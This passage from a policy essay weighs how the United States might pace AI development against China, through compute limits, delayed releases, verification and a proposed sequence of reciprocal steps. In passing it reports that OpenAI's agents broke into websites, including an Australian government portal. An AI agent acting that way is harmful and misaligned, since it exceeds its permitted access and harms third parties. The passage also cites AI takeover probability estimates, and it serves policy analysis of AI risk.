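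The first is a stopgap, and the project would choose the second or the third before moving to the fourth. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought have also set out how the United States might pace AI development. In ChinaTalk's view, many proposals amount to either limits on inputs or longer waits before release, and input limits would use up only part of the American lead.

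Compute limits would reduce the American lead less than they seem to, because capability grows with each doubling of compute, not with each added chip. An American lab that gave up half its compute would lose about 3¼ months of a 13-month lead on IFP's scale. The second option is much stricter. If companies now spend half their compute on research and training, it would cut that share to 5%, and the project assumes that published safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5%. This fivefold cut, from 50% to 10%, would eventually take about 7.5 months off the 13-month lead. With distillation still closing half of the remaining gap, American companies would be less than three months ahead.

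The nine-month rule has a different weakness. If Chinese labs are seven months behind and have no such rule, their researchers could use slightly better AI than American researchers are allowed to use. If the gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates, both would have about equally good AI, and American companies would still have far more compute. But those companies would be selling new models to the public, including any customers who distill them, before they could use the models in their own research.

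The project accepts that its numbers would have to change with China's conduct. The United States could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up. These limits are close to Osgood's graduated steps, since a government can reverse them within weeks if it can see what Chinese labs are doing.

Much of the regulation that officials describe as surrender would set the United States back far less than that word implies. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* listed the main proposals at the time: companies would publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the models can. A company can do all this without giving up a noticeable share of its compute.

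### Holding back finished models

Companies could also keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model, to allow more time for testing. This would hardly slow the growth of capabilities, so it is not really pacing, but according to ChinaTalk, American regulation is heading this way.

Delaying releases affects the two countries differently than limiting compute does. Suppose that drafting on American models puts Chinese labs six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and that American companies hold every model for an extra six months before release. Chinese labs would then lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' public models would narrow at first, because Chinese labs could still learn from those already on sale. The gap between their best models, including unreleased ones, would stay about the same or widen.

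American companies would lose some sales. That revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk, but some of it might. When the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched it off for everyone, just as a Chinese company was launching GLM 5.2 at less than a tenth of the price. Hindustan Times wrote that the ban gave users a reason to look at alternatives.

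Companies could go on using withheld models themselves, so delaying release protects the lead. For the same reason, Musk's version of pacing would not slow automated research. A government worried about that research would have to limit inputs as well.

### How much of the lead to spend

Almost everyone in this dispute wants the United States to be ahead, but for different reasons. Bessent treats the lead as protection against defeat. Anthropic, which sells AI and would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals, hopes that a commanding lead by 2028 would let democracies avoid a neck-and-neck race. Noahpinion expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Amodei sees the lead as time that democracies can use to slow down, and on that view a country that never slows down gets no safety from being ahead.

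Nobody seems to know how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer, she reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She thinks that many American fears rest on Chinese strengths that would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If officials keep raising such fears, they can justify postponing restraint indefinitely by saying that the United States must get ahead first.

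A government could avoid this by naming a reserve in advance. Suppose that it wants to stay at least three months ahead:

| Starting lead | Months it can spend | Half speed, China at full pace | Half speed, half of China's pace from drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 4 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 9 months | 6 | 12 months | 24 months |

Under the middle estimate of the gap, the United States could develop AI at half speed for eight months even if China did not slow down. Under the lowest estimate, it could hardly slow down at all. The uncertainty about the gap therefore matters as much as the dispute about drafting, and a cautious government would plan on the third column until it had evidence for the fourth.

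Restraint endangers the side that starts it when a less careful rival is about to reach the dangerous capability first, because much of the safety gained by slowing down is then lost. The AI Futures Project gives numbers for this, though only as an example. A full-speed transition from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Its fourth option might cut that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If China got there first at full speed, the world could face something like the original 75%, and the United States would also have lost its lead.

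The same slowdown is also worth more at some times than at others. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends moving slowly through the range of capabilities where safety work does the most good. The AI Futures Project agrees that time late in the transition is the most valuable, since more capable AI could help with safety research, and it criticises fixed compute shares because they use up most of the delay early. But waiting is risky, because AI may reach the dangerous range with little warning, and compounding would then mean that the United States loses more with each month at half speed.

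## Whether China would answer an American step

No American government has offered to slow AI to reassure China, so there is no direct evidence of how Beijing would respond. The closest evidence is from September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and Chinese state media treated his call as an attempt to hold China back. Later that month, however, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about accidents.

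### How Beijing read the call for a slower pace

Two days after Amodei published his essay, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, responded to the talk of slowing down. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Guo did not mention computer chips in the remarks Qi quotes.

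The minister of state security was more specific. According to The Insider, a Russian news site summarising a Washington Post report, he published an article that weekend in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. He accused some countries of using national security as a pretext for keeping advanced technology from others, and criticised American limits on chip exports under both Biden and Trump. He had probably written the article before Amodei's essay came out, although The Insider presents it as a reply.

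In Global Times, Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, told Qi that American companies' talk of slowing down was meant to keep competitors from narrowing the gap. He predicted that none of the companies would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The paper also ran a column that called Amodei's proposal part of a cold war playbook.

Amodei had given them grounds for this reading. In the same essay, he urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports and crack down on Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models. The chip controls may be good policy, but Osgood warned against mixing conciliation with threats, and Chinese officials received both together.

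Beijing may also see little difference between an American company and the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that attitude is common, the White House can undercut a company's offer by rejecting it, as Trump did within days.

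### The trouble with an offer from the leader

Ma's complaint resembles Reagan's objection that the Soviets had already finished their tests when they halted testing in 1985. Both suspected the other side of proposing restraint when that side would benefit most. The Chinese had better grounds for doubt than Reagan did, because Gorbachev had stopped testing, while the American companies had so far mostly talked. Anthropic's later six-week delay is slight evidence against Ma's prediction.

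The Chinese suspicion is also partly correct. If both countries worked at half speed for a year, a seven-month American lead would stay at seven months. If only the United States slowed, the lead would fall to between one and four months, depending on how much China relies on American models. China would therefore give up three to six months of catching up if it matched the American step.

The United States can accept restraint that preserves its lead, but such restraint does little to reassure China. China would be more convinced by a step that let it catch up, which is what Bessent and Johnson want to prevent. In the earlier cases, too, rivals refused to match a step when they thought it would leave them behind.

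A slower American pace could still benefit China. Patell and Guest discuss the fear that powerful AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against any rival indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible, but a government that believed it was might attack first. If Chinese leaders have this fear, a slower pace would give them more time to prepare, even if the gap stayed the same.

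### Evidence that China might reciprocate

Chinese leaders have their own worries about AI. In the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping said AI should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to be careful even if it doesn't trust Washington. In the Cold War cases, the rival's own reasons were the best guide to whether it would reciprocate.

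China has also been willing to talk:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | The first dialogue takes place; the two governments agree to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agree that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI |
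| 27 November 2026 | Date set for the next round of the dialogue |

In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests leaving disputes over chips to separate meetings, to create a better atmosphere for the AI talks. Some Chinese specialists evidently think the two subjects can be kept apart. But the first AI dialogue took place within the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and the vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

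*Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the September agreement as including a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House published similar terms but used Trump's preferred phrase, "super intelligence", in place of "AI", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two accounts agree on substance, unlike the superpowers' accounts of some of their arms talks.

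A quick message through the channel might prevent the security dilemma from turning an accident into a crisis. OpenAI's agents had broken into websites that summer, including an Australian government portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how, after a similar accident, Washington or Beijing would convince the other that it had not attacked on purpose.

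Chinese commentary on the dialogue was warmer than the reaction to Amodei. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) criticised technology barriers but proposed that the two countries share experience and improve their assessment of safety risks. Abiri's opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggested that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Both articles treat safety standards as a subject the two countries can discuss, though neither commits the Chinese government to anything.

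### Evidence that it would not

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. China has offered to talk about accidents, misuse and human control, but a country can discuss all of these while training models as quickly as possible. Xi may sincerely want safeguards without wanting to slow down.

Before the September summit, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China’s position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He may have said this without Xi's agreement, since The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs.

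The agreements are also vague. InfoCom noted that the governments announced the incident channel without giving a starting date, defining an incident or saying what information they would share. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said on 10 November that the two sides had held technical talks but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

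Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the two sides had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this understanding. By 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. A commander with that aim has a motive to make the human's role a formality.

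Trump told NBC that he and Xi had also agreed that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece. That left the details to officials, who were due to meet on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

China's position in the race is a more basic obstacle. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests that September's limited results may be nearly the most that relations between the two countries allow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

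China's record on arms control also gives reason to doubt that it would answer an American step. It has not joined the American pledge on anti-satellite tests, and it refuses limits on its nuclear weapons while the American arsenal is much larger. Beijing could make the same argument about AI, since American laboratories have far more computing power.

China would probably answer an American step on accidents or testing, because it has already agreed to discuss both. It would probably not match a slowdown while it is behind and the United States is tightening chip controls. This second judgement is less certain, because the only proposal China has rejected came from a company, and that company's own government rejected it too.

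### What outsiders can see

An American step can reassure China only if Chinese officials can tell that the United States has taken it. Patell and Guest identify two claims that China would have to believe: that the American systems it knows about are within the agreed limits, and that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. The methods for checking the first claim are still immature, and companies want to hide how their models work. Checking the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

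The table compares six possible first steps. The entries on cost are rough judgements.

| American step | Cost to the United States | What China could see | Reversibility | What China could do in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the largest training runs | Moderate, rising with time | Large data centres, but not what their chips are doing | Quick, apart from lost training time | Adopt a cap or disclose its largest runs |
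| Halt automated AI research | Potentially very high | Almost nothing | Immediate | Make the same promise |
| Delay the release of new models | Lost sales, but little of the lead | Release dates, but not when training ended | Immediate | Delay its own open models |
| Open a data centre to inspection | Some risk to secrets | That data centre only | Access can end, but inspectors keep what they learned | Open one of its own |
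| Ease some chip controls | Part of the lead | The full effect, since Chinese companies get the computing power | Immediate for rented chips, very hard for delivered ones | Ship more rare earths or stop copying American models |
| Promise not to use AI to threaten China's survival | Very low at first | The promise and any published rules for models | The United States could break it at any time | Make the same promise |

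China would find it hard to tell from outside whether American companies were obeying a cap on training. Suppose that a frontier model needs 100,000 chips for 100 days and that American companies have a million chips, most of them serving customers. They could divert a twentieth of those chips to the run for 200 days, and their data centres would look much the same from outside. If Chinese laboratories had a sixteenth as many chips, the same run would occupy all their chips for 160 days, so it would be harder to hide.

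For the same reason, a cap set at the size of the largest American runs would hardly restrict China. China could agree to it and give up almost nothing, so its agreement would reveal little about its intentions. A cap low enough to restrict both countries would require the United States to give up much more.

METR's staff inside Anthropic could help check a cap, but Beijing would have to trust an American nonprofit and would learn nothing about companies that had not admitted evaluators. A team that included experts from a third country would be more convincing to Beijing but harder for the companies to accept.

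A halt to automated research would address the danger Amodei worries about most, but it is the hardest step to check. The research uses the same models and chips whether a person or an AI designs the experiments, so an evaluator would need internal records and interviews to tell the difference. If one country cheated, its lead could compound before the other noticed.

With delayed release, by contrast, anyone can see when a model goes on sale, and the United States would keep its lead. But Beijing might think American companies were hiding their best models and depriving Chinese laboratories of something to learn from. Reciprocating would also be expensive for Chinese companies, which compete on cost, openness and distribution, according to a JPMorgan analysis that Qi quotes. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it can't take them back.

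Inspecting one data centre would show only what was happening there. Similarly, the Soviets who visited the Army's former germ laboratories in 1972 learned nothing about secret work elsewhere. A visit could still be useful practice, because both countries would have to work out what inspectors may measure without learning trade secrets.

Relaxing chip controls would be the clearest answer to China's suspicions, because China complains about them most. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own. China may therefore care little about being allowed to buy more of them.

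Rented computing power looks more promising. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Washington could restore some of this access for a trial period and end it within a day, whereas it could not take back chips that had reached China. Fully compensating Chinese laboratories for a slowdown would take much more computing power. On IFP's figures, they would need about twice what they have now to gain three months, which is the least they would lose by matching a year-long American slowdown to half speed.

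### A promise not to threaten China's survival

Patell and Guest's paper is about the last step in the table. They use "restraint" to mean convincing rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to destroy or subjugate them, even if it could do so easily. The term does not refer to slowing down.

Ordinary costly signals work badly here. Suppose that avoiding a war is worth 10 to the United States, and that an aggressive American government would gain another 40 by later using its AI against China. A peaceful government would sacrifice up to 10 now for China's trust. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 50, so it would be willing to match any gesture a peaceful one made. China therefore can't tell from an American sacrifice made in advance which kind of government it faces.

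A deposit would work better, because the United States would lose it only by breaking the promise. In this example, a deposit worth more than 40 would make aggression unprofitable, while a peaceful government would lose nothing. Patell and Guest discuss placing resources in escrow for this purpose, but they note that overwhelming power might be worth more than any deposit.

A country's conduct now is also poor evidence of how it would behave with far more power, and its leaders will change. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems. Osgood's graduated steps face both, because China would be judging a future America by small concessions from the present one.

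Companies could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. China could read a published specification, but training does not always make a model follow it. Anyone with the model's weights can cheaply remove this training, so a government could keep a copy without it.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme conditions. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the advantage would last, or that the United States would use it against them. Modest reassurance might then be enough to make a preventive attack unattractive. That is a reason to make the promise, together with other measures, but it doesn't give China a reason to slow down.

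### If China moved first

A Chinese initiative would avoid the main problem with an American one. The United States is ahead, so it could match a Chinese pause without being left behind, as Eisenhower matched the Soviet test halt of 1958. A Chinese pause would also weaken Bessent's argument that the United States cannot pause because China won't.

China would risk more with such a pause, since it would fall further behind if Washington did not respond. American officials might also dismiss it as an attempt to get chips, or as a pause that Chinese companies needed anyway because they were short of computing power. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology.

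Congress might be a better audience, as it was for Andropov's halt to anti-satellite tests. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on it to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA. Her party will control Congress from January 2027, though Trump could still veto a bill. Members who want a law could defend it more easily if China had already acted.

China's best opening step might be to stop its companies from training on the outputs of American models, a real sacrifice because it would slow Chinese progress. American companies could partly check this from their own traffic, as Anthropic did when it counted the messages that Chinese companies had collected. Companies can use false accounts to hide their collection, but a large and lasting fall in it would be hard to fake. China could also quickly reverse the step if the United States gave nothing in return.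 The main obstacle is pride, because Beijing would have to restrict a practice that Washington calls theft.

### A possible sequence

An American government that wanted to try Osgood's method could first decide how much of its lead to protect, say three months. It would then brief Beijing privately before each announcement, invite China to respond however it chose, and avoid new chip restrictions until the series of announcements ended.

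| Month | American step | Possible Chinese answer | If China does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start reporting serious AI incidents that could affect China | Report its own | Continue |
| 3 | Restore some access to rented chips for 90 days | Ship more rare earths | Let the access end |
| 5 | Invite Chinese and third-country experts to one data centre | Invite them to a Chinese one | Offer one more visit |
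| 7 | Start no training run above a published size for 30 days | Pause too, or stop copying American models | Do not extend the pause |
| 10 | Pause for 60 days, only if China has answered the first pause | Pause for as long | End the series |

The steps are of different kinds and grow gradually, as Osgood advised. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, so Washington would have to start by writing its own. The first pause is short enough to be safe even on a low estimate of the American lead. If the United States were only four months ahead and made no progress for a month, it would still be three months ahead.

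This sequence also needs a stopping rule, because a lead in AI may compound. The government would end the series if 12 months passed without a Chinese answer that involved a real sacrifice. It would stop immediately if it estimated that the lead had fallen below three months, or if it learned that a Chinese laboratory was close to automating its research. It could continue the incident reports in any case, since they are useful even if only one side sends them.

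The sequence would most likely fail at the first pause. China could answer the first three steps without giving up much, and it would have as much reason to do so if it meant to exploit American restraint as if it only wanted security. The pause is the first step that China could not match without reducing its chance of catching up. If China refused, Washington would not know whether China meant to exploit the pause or was afraid of staying behind. A Chinese offer to stop copying American models would be a better sign than a matching pause, because the pause would be harder to check.

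The United States could also ruin the sequence. The Commerce Department issued its November restrictions three days before Trump met Xi. If it issued new restrictions halfway through the sequence, Beijing would probably conclude that the conciliatory steps had been a cover for containment. American officials might then take China's silence as proof that it had never intended to reciprocate.
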